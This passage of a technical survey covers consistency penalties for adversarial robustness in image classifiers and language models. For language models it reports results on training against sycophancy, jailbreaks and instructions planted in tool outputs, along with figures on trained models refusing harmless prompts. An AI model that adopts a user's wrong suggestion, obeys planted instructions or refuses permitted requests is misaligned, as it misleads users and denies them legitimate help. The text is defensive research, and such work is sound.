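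TRADES also kept its lead over the original adversarially trained network, whose score fell from 47.04% to 44.04%. It compares less favourably with adversarial training in general. In the same evaluation, a larger network that Rice, Wong and Kolter had trained adversarially, without a consistency penalty, scored 53.42% with a natural accuracy of 85.34%. TRADES does produce more robust networks than ordinary training, but much of its original lead may have come from a weak baseline.

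### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) introduced the best-known consistency penalty to fail a stronger attack, a year before TRADES. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, they trained networks to give similar logits to an image and an attacked copy of it, and claimed the best accuracy under attack at the time. On ImageNet, with a radius of 16/255 and an attacker trying to force one particular wrong class, they reported 27.9% accuracy, compared with 1.5% for adversarial training.

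Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, found that the accuracy of the released network fell sharply when they raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 100. With up to 1,000 steps, the network classified 0.6% of the images correctly, and the attack produced its target class 98.6% of the time. The penalty had made the loss bumpier around each image, so the attack needed more steps to succeed. Kannan and colleagues accepted this result for the released network but replied that their published figures came from other networks, which they had not released.

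Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained their own networks for *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018). They also tested two related methods from the adversarial logit pairing paper that need less computation: clean logit pairing, which pulls the logits of different clean images together, and logit squeezing, which penalises large logits. The table gives accuracy under a default ten-step PGD attack and under one with 400 larger steps and 100 random restarts. The radius of 16/255 is twice the usual one for CIFAR-10, so all the figures are low.

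| Training method | CIFAR-10, default | CIFAR-10, strong | Tiny ImageNet, default | Tiny ImageNet, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 2.8 | 0.0 | 12.2 | 0.7 |
| Logit squeezing | 27.0 | 1.7 | 12.8 | 0.8 |
| Adversarial logit pairing alone | 23.6 | 10.7 | 17.2 | 0.8 |
| Half adversarial training | 18.6 | 7.3 | 25.1 | 9.4 |
| Half adversarial training + pairing | 21.8 | 10.5 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
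| Full adversarial training | 16.0 | 6.7 | 25.5 | 16.3 |
| Full adversarial training + pairing | 19.0 | 6.4 | 25.4 | 16.5 |

On CIFAR-10, logit squeezing looks like the best defence under the default attack but gives almost no protection under the strong one. Adversarial logit pairing does better, raising accuracy under attack by three or four points when half of the images in the label loss are clean and half attacked. When the label loss already covers only attacked images, pairing has no measurable benefit, and on Tiny ImageNet it lowers natural accuracy by four points. This suggests that pairing is more a partial substitute for adversarial training than a separate source of robustness. Each figure comes from 1,000 test images, so differences of a point or less mean little.

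Like adversarial logit pairing, TRADES trains on clean images with a consistency penalty, but it may be less prone to the same failure because its search for perturbations maximises the same divergence that training then reduces. Adversarial logit pairing searches for the perturbation that most increases the label loss, which may not be the one that most increases its penalty.

### Gradient masking in TRADES

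TRADES can nevertheless fail in a similar way, and does so unpredictably. Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients mislead an attack although harmful perturbations still exist. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-100 with a penalty weight of 3, changing only the random seed. One network had an accuracy of 24.4% under ten-step PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack, a normal gap. Another had a higher accuracy under PGD, 28.7%, but only 10.4% under AutoAttack, about half that of the first network.

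The fault showed up under Square Attack, which uses less information about the network than PGD does and should be weaker, but cut the second network's accuracy to 12.2%. Li and colleagues then repeated the training ten times for each of several settings. They counted a run as unstable if accuracy was at least eight percentage points higher under PGD than under Square Attack.

| Penalty weight | Batches of 128 | Batches of 256 | Batches of 512 |
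|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 6 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 removed the problem at a weight of 3 but not at a weight of 1. The problem was worse with more classes. On CIFAR-10, only one of six runs was unstable at a weight of 1, and none were at 3 or 6. The published TRADES network used CIFAR-10 and a weight of 6, so it probably didn't have this problem, and its small loss under AutoAttack is consistent with that.

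Tuning the penalty's weight with PGD alone can lead to a choice that leaves the network vulnerable to stronger attacks. In runs where the learning rate fell during training, CIFAR-100 networks with a weight of 1 averaged 4.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 24.4% for those with a weight of 6. Under PGD, the averages were much closer, at 28.8% and 29.4%. The lower weight also gave higher accuracy on clean images, 62.7% compared with 55.7%, so it would seem the better choice to anyone who hadn't run AutoAttack.

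To see when the fault develops, Li and colleagues measured how far the search was from finishing. If g is the gradient of the label loss at the point x′ where the search stopped, the measure is

ε‖g‖₁ − (x′ − x)·g

The first term is the largest increase from x to any point in the l∞ ball under a linear estimate with slope g, and the second is the increase from x to x′ under the same estimate. The measure is zero if every pixel has moved as far as it can in the direction of its gradient. In an unstable run, the measure jumped. In some of the following epochs, accuracy was higher on the perturbed training images than on the clean ones, which can't happen if the search is finding harmful perturbations. The gradient of the KL term spiked in the same batches, while the gradient of the label loss stayed steady.

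Li and colleagues infer that the network had learned to defeat the search itself. Teymourian and colleagues study a similar failure, catastrophic overfitting, in one-step adversarial training, where accuracy under the training attack can also exceed clean accuracy. But TRADES used ten steps, so a multi-step search doesn't always prevent this kind of failure.

Some unstable runs recovered on their own after one unusually large weight update, and Li and colleagues based a remedy on this. When the measure exceeds a threshold at the end of an epoch, they add Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch. They also never select a network from an epoch above the threshold. For the seeds that had been unstable, average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.9% to 20.0%, the same as in normal runs, and clean accuracy was within half a percentage point of normal. Perturbing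 the weights during training, an established way to improve robustness, did not cure the instability. A higher penalty weight, larger batches or a lower learning rate also makes instability less likely, and a gradient-free attack after training can be used to check whether it has occurred.

### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

TRADES treats some loss of natural accuracy as unavoidable, though its size can be adjusted. The striped example and an earlier theoretical example by Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in which no classifier is both accurate and robust, support this view. More data wouldn't remove the trade-off in either example.

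Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, object that such examples don't describe ordinary photographs. People classify clean and perturbed photographs equally well because they can't see the perturbations researchers normally allow, so at least one classifier is both accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues' finding that CIFAR-10 images of different classes lie far apart supports the same conclusion. Raghunathan and colleagues also found that the accuracy gap between ordinary and adversarial training shrinks as the number of labelled images grows, which we wouldn't expect if accuracy and robustness inherently conflicted.

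One possible explanation for a classifier's vulnerability to attack is limited data, together with the way a learning method fills in what the data leave open. In a small linear regression, for example, the true rule multiplies three inputs by weights of 1, 0.1 and some third number, then adds the results. The only training example has inputs (0, 0, 1), so it reveals only the third weight. Like many learning methods, this one chooses the smallest weights that fit the data, so it sets the first two to zero, with errors of 1 and 0.1.

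If we now add the example (1, 1, 0) with its correct answer, 1.1, the smallest weights that fit are 0.55 and 0.55. The error on the first weight falls to 0.45, but the error on the second rises from 0.1 to 0.45. If the first input has a variance of 1 in the test data and the second has a variance of 10, the average squared error doubles from 1.1 to 2.2. The added example makes the predictions worse even though the true rule fits it exactly. Raghunathan and colleagues argue that perturbed training images can worsen a neural network's predictions in the same way.

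Their remedy is robust self-training. An ordinary network learns from labelled images, then labels a large set of unlabelled ones. A second network trains for robustness on both sets. For linear regression without noise and with unlimited unlabelled data, they prove that this never increases the error on clean inputs and makes the robust error equal to the clean error. They also tested it on CIFAR-10, with 500,000 extra images and a 20-step attack.

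| Training method | Extra images | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| Adversarial training | no | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| TRADES | no | 84.0 | 55.4 |
| Consistency penalty alone on extra images | yes | 83.2 | 56.5 |
| Robust self-training with adversarial training | yes | 91.8 | 58.5 |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | yes | 89.7 | 63.1 |

The fourth row is the most informative about consistency penalties because its method, an extension of virtual adversarial training, uses the extra images only to penalize inconsistent predictions. Compared with TRADES, this raises robust accuracy by one point and lowers natural accuracy by nearly one point. When the extra images also carry the first network's labels, both accuracies rise by six to eight points. The labels specify which class the network should predict for each image, while the penalty only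 requires its predictions to agree.

These results show that part of the drop in natural accuracy is avoidable, but the best natural accuracy among the robust networks is still more than three points below that of ordinary training. The effect on natural accuracy also depends on the perturbations. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained against rotations and shifts instead of small changes to every pixel, natural accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0%, even without extra images.

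Pang and colleagues attribute part of the conflict to the loss function. Switching to squared error recovered two points of natural accuracy, though they made other changes at the same time. A theoretical analysis by Min and colleagues (2020), as Raghunathan and colleagues describe it, partly reconciles the two sides. If perturbations are large enough to change the true answer, the conflict remains however much data there is. If they are smaller, the accuracy gap first grows with more data and then disappears. The striped example belongs to the first case, because a shift of ε moves an input into a strip with the other label. A classifier that follows the strips is then counted as wrong under attack, even though it labels the shifted input correctly.

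### When the prediction ought to change

The same thing can happen with real images. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020, *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*) looked for small perturbations that change what a person sees but not what the network predicts. Changing 20 pixels can turn an MNIST 3 into a 5, and a network robust to 20-pixel changes still predicts 3.

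Their automated method takes a digit and finds the training image of a different class that is most similar after small rotations and shifts. It then changes the original towards that image while staying within the allowed radius. They also made some examples by hand. People labelled the results, and an attempt succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

| l∞ radius | Automated changes that succeeded | Handmade changes that succeeded |
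|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

They tried these images on a network with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test digits, no perturbation of up to 0.4 could change its correct answer. The network agreed with people on 60% of the automated examples and 12% of the handmade ones. The guarantee held, but it led to these errors because the network kept its answer even after the digit had changed.

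On MNIST at the standard radius of 0.3, a classifier that always agreed with people would change its answer on the 26% of digits that the perturbation turned into other digits. The standard test would count each change as an error, so this classifier could score at most about 74%. TRADES scored 95.6% under PGD, and the ratio attack in AutoAttack did not bring it down to 74%. Unless a stronger attack does, some of its score comes from keeping the original answer on digits that have changed. The 26% is estimated from a small sample of digits, but the test's bias toward unchanged answers is clear.

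A worst-case consistency penalty encourages this behaviour. If the perturbation set contains an image of another class, a good classifier's prediction changes most at that image, so the search finds it and training teaches the network to ignore the change. A smaller radius avoids the problem for some inputs but leaves the network too sensitive for others, because pixel distance doesn't match what people see. Tramèr and colleagues show an ImageNet photograph in which a change of l₂ length 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length leaves the bird in place. They also prove that constructing a distance that always matches human labels is as hard as the classification task, since one could use that distance to classify any image by its nearest labelled neighbour.

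The problem is probably minor for CIFAR-10 with perturbations of 0.031, because its classes lie far apart. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which networks had become robust to large perturbations, and they expect the conflict to appear on other tasks as robustness improves. Excessive invariance can also arise without consistency penalties. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues found it in ordinary deep networks, where they could change the class-specific content of almost any image without changing the network's internal activations. They attribute this invariance partly to the cross-entropy loss.

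### Random noise and certified robustness

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that does not depend on any attack. To classify an image, it adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. If the winning class gets a share p of the votes, and p is more than half, no perturbation with an l₂ length below

σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative probability. The formula is easiest to see for a flat decision boundary. If the boundary is at distance D, the noise stays on the right side of it with probability Φ(D/σ), so p reveals D. A flat boundary turns out to be the worst case, so the guarantee also holds for curved ones. In practice p is an estimate from a finite number of copies, so the certificate comes with a small chance of error.

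The certified radius grows with agreement among the noisy copies. With σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.06 when 60% of the copies agree, 0.32 when 90% agree and 0.58 when 99% agree. Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, therefore train for agreement by penalizing the KL divergence between the average prediction over noisy copies and the prediction for each copy. Computing this penalty doesn't require a search for adversarial perturbations.

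Random noise protects a smoothed classifier, although it gave stability training no protection. Stability training produces a network that classifies each image in one pass, so an attacker needs only one sensitive direction to fool it. A smoothed classifier depends on the network's average behaviour over copies of the image with large random noise added, and a small perturbation changes the distribution of those copies only slightly.

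The guarantee has its own drawbacks. Each classification takes many passes through the network, and the noise hides detail. For a CIFAR-10 image, the largest l∞ ball that fits inside an l₂ ball of radius 0.58 has a radius of only about 0.01, a third of the usual 0.031. And because the certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same, Tramèr and colleagues' objection applies to it as much as to any other measure of invariance.

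### Recent results

KL consistency penalties are still standard baselines. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) compares several of them with adversarial training on two networks. MART is based on TRADES but gives the KL term more weight on images that the network is likely to get wrong. Each table cell lists natural accuracy, accuracy under PGD and accuracy under C&W, in that order.

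| Training method | CIFAR-10, 18-layer | CIFAR-10, wide 50-layer | CIFAR-100, 18-layer | CIFAR-100, wide 50-layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 82.0 / 45.8 / 44.9 | 76.5 / 46.5 / 44.3 | 54.5 / 22.5 / 21.2 | 49.6 / 24.0 / 22.0 |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 81.2 / 46.7 / 45.6 | 72.5 / 44.4 / 41.5 | 54.9 / 23.8 / 22.0 | 44.4 / 23.1 / 20.8 |
| TRADES | 79.6 / 48.8 / 45.9 | 74.0 / 44.4 / 40.8 | 53.6 / 26.7 / 22.7 | 49.9 / 23.0 / 19.2 |
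| MART | 78.6 / 51.3 / 47.0 | 69.9 / 46.8 / 42.3 | 52.1 / 26.9 / 23.5 | 42.6 / 24.7 / 21.2 |

On the smaller network, TRADES beats adversarial training by three to four points under PGD but by only one to one and a half under C&W. On the wide network, adversarial training beats TRADES under both attacks. MART has the highest PGD accuracy in every column, but adversarial training beats it under C&W on the wide network. Li and colleagues' results are a reason to include AutoAttack, especially for CIFAR-100, but this comparison doesn't. Still, these results don't suggest that a consistency penalty reliably beats adversarial training.

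Extra data has raised robust accuracy more than changes to the penalty have. In Croce and Hein's 2020 evaluation, the most robust CIFAR-10 network at the standard radius of 8/255 was trained by robust self-training with TRADES and scored 59.5% under AutoAttack. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) also used the TRADES loss, and added training images generated by a diffusion model to reach 70.7%.

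## How is the penalty applied to language models that generate text?

A language model that writes an answer makes a separate prediction for every token, over a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. Each prediction depends on the prompt and on the part of the answer already written. With a vocabulary of 50,000 there are 2.5 billion possible answers of just two tokens, so a program can't compare the probabilities of all answers directly. The penalty instead takes one fixed answer y, places it after both prompts, and adds up the divergences at its tokens:

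Σₜ KL( p(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ p(· | x′, y₁…yₜ₋₁) )

Here x is the clean prompt, x′ the perturbed one, and y₁…yₜ₋₁ the part of the answer before token t. Both predictions follow the same partial answer, so any difference between them comes from the prompts.

Suppose the first token is "Yes" or "No", with probabilities (0.9, 0.1) after the clean prompt and (0.6, 0.4) after the perturbed one. The divergence at that token is 0.226. If the first token is "Yes", the predictions for the second token are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5), with a divergence of 0.193. If it is "No", the two predictions for the second token are the same. The penalty is then 0.419 on an answer that starts with "Yes" and 0.226 on one that starts with "No". If the model samples its answers from the clean prompt, 90% of them start with "Yes" and the average penalty is 0.400, which equals the KL divergence between the two distributions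 over whole answers.

That equality, the chain rule for KL, depends on where the answers come from. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) uses the opposite direction, KL(perturbed‖clean), so the equality requires answers that the model generates from the perturbed prompt. If the answers come from another source, such as a dataset, the sum is only a proxy for the divergence between whole answers.

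Many methods divide the sum by the number of tokens, so a single decisive token counts for little in a long answer. If the predictions differ by 0.226 at one token out of 100 and agree at the rest, the average is about 0.002. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) similarly objects to treating the whole answer as a single unit, because some segments are much less stable than others.

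*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* describes prompt perturbation consistency learning (PPCL), a 2024 method, as averaging each prompt's predictions over all answer tokens before computing one Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence between the averages. This can hide disagreement at individual tokens. If one prompt gives (0.9, 0.1) and then (0.1, 0.9), and the other gives the same two predictions in reverse order, both averages are (0.5, 0.5) and the penalty is zero, although the JS divergence at each token is 0.368.

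A few tokens can account for most of the divergence between two next-token predictions, even when the vocabulary is large. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) compared predictions for prompts with and without information about the user's identity. In the high-divergence cases it inspected, 20 tokens accounted for over 90% of the JS divergence, out of vocabularies of 33,000 to 152,000 tokens.

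### Training on the model's own clean answers

*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) replaced the explicit divergence with ordinary fine-tuning on text. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) samples an answer y from the initial model after the clean prompt, then trains the model to produce y after the perturbed prompt. The loss is −log Q(y), where Q(y) is the probability the model being trained assigns to the whole answer after the perturbed prompt.

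This loss contains no divergence, but it minimises one on average. Let P be the initial model's distribution over answers to the clean prompt. The average loss over sampled answers is a cross-entropy, so it again equals a KL divergence plus an entropy:

Σ P(y) (−log Q(y)) = KL(P‖Q) + H(P)

The initial model stays frozen, so the entropy H(P) is constant and training can reduce only KL(P‖Q). *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the same identity for single tokens.

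For one-token answers with P = (0.9, 0.1) and Q = (0.6, 0.4), the loss is 0.511 when the sample is the first answer and 0.916 when it is the second. The average loss is 0.551, which is the KL divergence of 0.226 plus the entropy of P, 0.325. The gradient for the first logit is −0.4 or +0.6, depending on the sample. Its average is −0.3, the same as the gradient of KL with a frozen clean prediction. BCT therefore resembles a consistency penalty with a stop-gradient, but its updates are noisier and its target stays the same throughout training.

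The argument holds only if the answers are random samples from P. Chua and colleagues met this condition by sampling at temperature 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Always taking the most likely answer would train the model to be more confident than it was on the clean prompt. Discarding some answers, such as all those that comply with a harmful request, also changes the target.

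Another limitation of BCT is that it trains the model only to continue good answers. In use, the model continues its own text, which may have gone wrong in the first sentence. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) therefore has the model being trained, called the student, write the answers itself from the perturbed prompt. The student is trained to match the predictions of a teacher that is given the clean prompt.

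### The KL term in reinforcement learning from human feedback

Another KL term is common in language-model training, and it is easy to mistake for a consistency penalty. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to write answers that get high scores from a reward model, which they have trained on people's preferences. They usually subtract a penalty from the score:

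β · KL( π(· | x) ‖ π₀(· | x) )

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is a frozen copy from before this training. Both receive the same prompt x. The penalty limits how far training for a high score can move the model from its earlier behaviour. A consistency penalty instead compares predictions for two different prompts.

The two terms can conflict. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.9 when asked directly and 0.6 when the user suggests a wrong one. Before training, the model and its copy are identical, so the RLHF term is zero for both prompts. The consistency penalty is 0.226. If training raises the 0.6 to 0.9, the consistency penalty falls to zero, but the RLHF term for the second prompt rises to 0.226.

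Some methods use both comparisons. *RAISED* (2026) trains language-model agents to ignore instructions that an attacker has planted in the output of a tool, such as a web search. A frozen model makes predictions on the clean text, and the student learns to match them when given either the clean text or a version with planted instructions. Matching them on the altered text trains the student for consistency. Matching them on the clean text limits drift, as the RLHF term does, although the KL divergence is taken in the other direction.

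### Ways to perturb a prompt

Prompt perturbations range from typing errors and synonyms to complete rewordings. In one example from a reasoning dataset, the model must choose between two explanations for why someone's view of a cinema screen was blocked. Depending on the template, it is told to pick the best option, the most plausible cause or the more likely continuation, and the options may come before or after the question.

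Other perturbations add text to the prompt. A user may state an opinion, and a model is called sycophantic if it adopts that opinion instead of the better answer it would otherwise have given. A jailbreak surrounds a harmful request with text meant to make the model comply, for instance by asking it to play a role.

Some researchers perturb the model's internal numbers instead of the text. *Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) combines noise with a KL penalty between two softmax outputs. *Learning Perturbations to Extrapolate Your LLM* (2026) learns how to perturb the embeddings during pre-training but does not penalise disagreement between predictions.

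### Training GPT-3.5 to ignore suggestions

Chua and colleagues applied BCT to chain-of-thought answers, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. When a prompt hints at a wrong answer, models often write reasoning that supports that answer without mentioning the hint. Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo with only one kind of hint, in which the user suggests an answer. They used 64 wordings of the hint, varied its place in the prompt, and chose the suggested answer at random, so it was sometimes correct.

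The training set had 10,000 such examples and 10,000 ordinary instructions. A control model was trained on a similar mixture with about the same amount of text, but with its own answers to clean prompts, so it never saw a hint. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model chose a particular wrong answer after a hint, minus the percentage on which it chose that answer without one. For "Are you sure?" and the swapped options, the table gives the percentage of answers that changed. The questions came from datasets that weren't used in training, and the figures are averages over eight runs per method.

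| Hint or change | Before training | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Worked example has a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Black square marks an answer | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Irrelevant fact about an answer | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Model must explain a wrong answer already given | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Betting examples encourage hindsight | 34 | 33 | 25 |
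| Prompt argues for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Two options swap places | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight hints not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

BCT has a large effect on the trained hint. On the other eight, it lowers the average by 16 points, but the control lowers it by five, so about a third of the improvement comes from further fine-tuning of any kind. BCT does not reduce the effect of option order, for which no clean prompt exists because two options must come in some order.

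Most side effects were small. Accuracy on clean questions fell from 62.9% to 61.5%, compared with a fall to 61.1% for the control. Performance on an instruction-following test did not fall. Accuracy dropped more, from 52.4% to 45.0%, on tasks that require the model to repeat a user's mistakes. The model had apparently become less likely to reproduce errors even when the task called for it.

### Matching answers or matching activations

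Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared BCT with a method that works inside the network. Activation consistency training (ACT) minimises

average over layers and tokens of ‖h(x′) − h₀(x)‖²

where h is the list of numbers that the network holds for a token after a given layer and h₀ is the same list in the frozen initial model. ACT compares only the stretch of text at the end of the prompt that both versions share, and it doesn't use an answer at all.

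A preliminary experiment suggested that this could work. Irpan and colleagues ran Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, on prompts containing a wrong suggestion and replaced its activations with those from the clean prompt. The model then avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Replacing the activations in a single layer raised the rate to only 65%.

They then trained four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash with each method. For sycophancy, they trained on questions like those of Chua and colleagues and tested on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. Each cell gives the percentages before training, after BCT and after ACT, in that order.

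| Model | Avoids the suggested wrong answer | MMLU accuracy without suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.7 / 64.0 | 61.0 / 61.6 / 58.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 80.0 / 82.4 | 76.9 / 78.7 / 77.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 74.0 / 73.3 | 65.9 / 66.0 / 66.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 79.5 / 80.1 | 81.4 / 82.3 / 83.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 89.2 / 86.7 | 90.3 / 89.1 / 87.8 |

The methods are about equally good on the Gemma models. On Gemini, BCT gains three points, while ACT's gain of less than one point is within the margin of error. Irpan and colleagues write that ACT tends to have smaller side effects on MMLU, but the table shows larger ones. ACT lowers accuracy by about two and a half points on the smallest model and on Gemini, while BCT lowers it by about one point on Gemini and not at all on the others.

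For jailbreaks, they kept only harmful requests that the model refused when asked directly but answered when jailbroken, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model. They tested on two collections of harmful prompts, ClearHarm and WildguardTest, and two of harmless prompts that look harmful, XSTest and WildJailbreak. The cells give the percentage of prompts that the model answered, in the same order as before.

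| Model | ClearHarm (harmful) | WildguardTest (harmful) | XSTest (harmless) | WildJailbreak (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4 / 2.1 / 16.9 | 39.2 / 16.8 / 21.9 | 69.8 / 67.4 / 69.8 | 95.2 / 92.2 / 93.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3 / 3.5 / 13.5 | 44.4 / 17.4 / 24.6 | 74.4 / 72.1 / 75.6 | 93.3 / 90.5 / 95.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8 / 33.7 / 72.4 | 51.4 / 20.3 / 43.2 | 89.5 / 86.0 / 89.5 | 98.1 / 92.4 / 100 |
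| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 / 11.0 / 56.3 | 55.5 / 18.4 / 38.7 | 93.0 / 93.0 / 94.2 | 97.1 / 89.4 / 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8 / 2.9 / 52.2 | 47.2 / 8.4 / 24.0 | 89.5 / 77.9 / 81.4 | 98.1 / 73.1 / 95.2 |

BCT prevented far more harmful answers, but on Gemini it also made the model refuse a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts. Other BCT settings prevented fewer harmful answers and caused fewer refusals of harmless prompts. Irpan and colleagues conclude that ACT had "virtually no impact on benign refusals". That matches the results for the Gemma models. On Gemini, the share of XSTest prompts answered fell by eight percentage points with ACT, though XSTest has only 86 prompts and the margins of error overlap. A language model judged all the answers. On a sample of hard cases, the researchers agreed with it 91% of the time about harmful answers and 79% of the time about refusals.

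The two methods change the network differently. When Gemma 3 4B was trained to resist sycophancy, BCT increased the distance between activations and ACT barely reduced the BCT loss, so similar answers evidently don't require similar activations. Using both losses to train Gemini against jailbreaks gave about the same result as BCT alone.

Irpan and colleagues also argue for training on answers freshly generated by the model itself. In the sycophancy experiment, training Gemini on old answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo cut its MMLU accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4%. In the jailbreak experiment, however, training on answers from the previous Gemini model caused no similar harm. Gemini then answered 87.5% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, more than it did after BCT.

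None of their baselines trains on clean prompts with clean answers, as the control of Chua and colleagues did. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) suggests that such a control matters. BCT raised refusals on ClearHarm from 49% to 87%, while ordinary instruction training raised them to 65%, about 40% of the gain. On sycophancy in new multiple-choice questions, ordinary training improved results by 9 points and BCT by 5.8.

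### Does a penalty help with paraphrases?

Training against sycophancy doesn't make a model consistent in general. Chua and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 ten paraphrases of each question and measured the entropy of its answers, which is zero if all the answers agree. The entropy was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 bits after either BCT or the control training.

Training directly on paraphrases helps, but the divergence penalty may contribute little. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) fine-tuned four models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets with new kinds of task. Every dataset had several prompt templates. They compared PPCL, which adds its JS divergence penalty to the label loss, with training on varied templates without a penalty. The cells give the average score over all templates and the score on the worst template. Scores measure overlap with the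 correct answer on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | One template | Several templates, shuffled | All templates of an example in one batch | PPCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.4 / 30.8 | 54.9 / 41.6 | 55.6 / 45.2 | 52.1 / 36.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.4 / 41.6 | 66.3 / 47.7 | 65.5 / 46.7 | 65.9 / 48.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 47.9 / 21.0 | 53.1 / 31.1 | 52.4 / 37.9 | 53.1 / 31.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.9 / 51.9 | 63.4 / 47.3 | 64.8 / 46.4 | 64.9 / 47.0 |

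PPCL usually beats training on one template, but training on shuffled templates without a penalty does about as well or better on three of the four models. Both controls differ from PPCL in more than the penalty, so small differences in results are weak evidence of the penalty's effect. On Llama-3.1-8B, PPCL had the highest average accuracy and the highest worst-template accuracy when the models only had to rank given answers.

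On familiar tasks, the penalty reduced the divergence between templates. For Llama-3.2-1B, the JS divergence was 0.047 after training on one template, 0.015 with shuffled templates and 0.011 with PPCL, so most of the reduction came from shuffling the templates. On the new tasks the order reversed, with divergences of 0.033 for one template, 0.038 for shuffled templates and 0.040 for PPCL. Raising the penalty's weight on Qwen3-0.6B didn't improve the average score, which stayed near 50 for weights from 0.1 to 10 and fell to 35 at 100.

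*Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of the divergence terms more cleanly. Its method needs no labelled data. The model answers each question under 4 to 15 templates, and the majority answer becomes the training label for all of them. A JS penalty draws the most confident majority predictions together, and a KL penalty draws the remaining predictions towards their average. The control is trained on the majority label alone.

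On 11 datasets with a 3-billion-parameter model, the full method raised the average F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by 8.9 points, and the control raised it by 8.4. The share of template pairs that led to the same answer rose by 11.6 points with the full method and 11.7 with the control. So nearly all of the improvement comes from the majority vote. An older method that trains the model to make similar predictions for different templates, without a vote, raised F1 by 1.4 points and slightly lowered agreement between templates.

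### Copying wrong answers

Both the majority answer and the clean answer can be wrong. In the BCT experiments, GPT-3.5 answered 62.9% of the clean test questions correctly. If it did about as well on the training questions, over a third of the answers that BCT trained it to repeat were wrong. Chua and colleagues accept this because they want reasoning that doesn't depend on hidden influences, and consistent mistakes are at least predictable.

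Hejabi and colleagues found that consistency training raised agreement between templates from 85.0% to 87.0% but lowered the F1 score from 11.5 to 10.0 on a dataset about word meanings, where the model's majority answers were least reliable. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a medical model that answers questions about images reached the constant solution, answering "Yes" to every question, when trained with only a symmetrised KL penalty between paraphrases. Adding a label loss prevented this.

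Irpan and colleagues note that consistency training could also make a model consistently unsafe, so they kept only requests that the model refused when asked directly. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) argues that the method can reinforce a model's existing bad behaviour.

### When the added text should change the answer

A user's suggestion is sometimes good evidence. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.6 and answer B 0.4, and a user who is right 80% of the time on such questions suggests B. If the user's errors are independent of the model's, the probability of B should rise to 0.32/(0.32 + 0.12) = 0.73, but a consistency penalty trains the model to keep it at 0.4.

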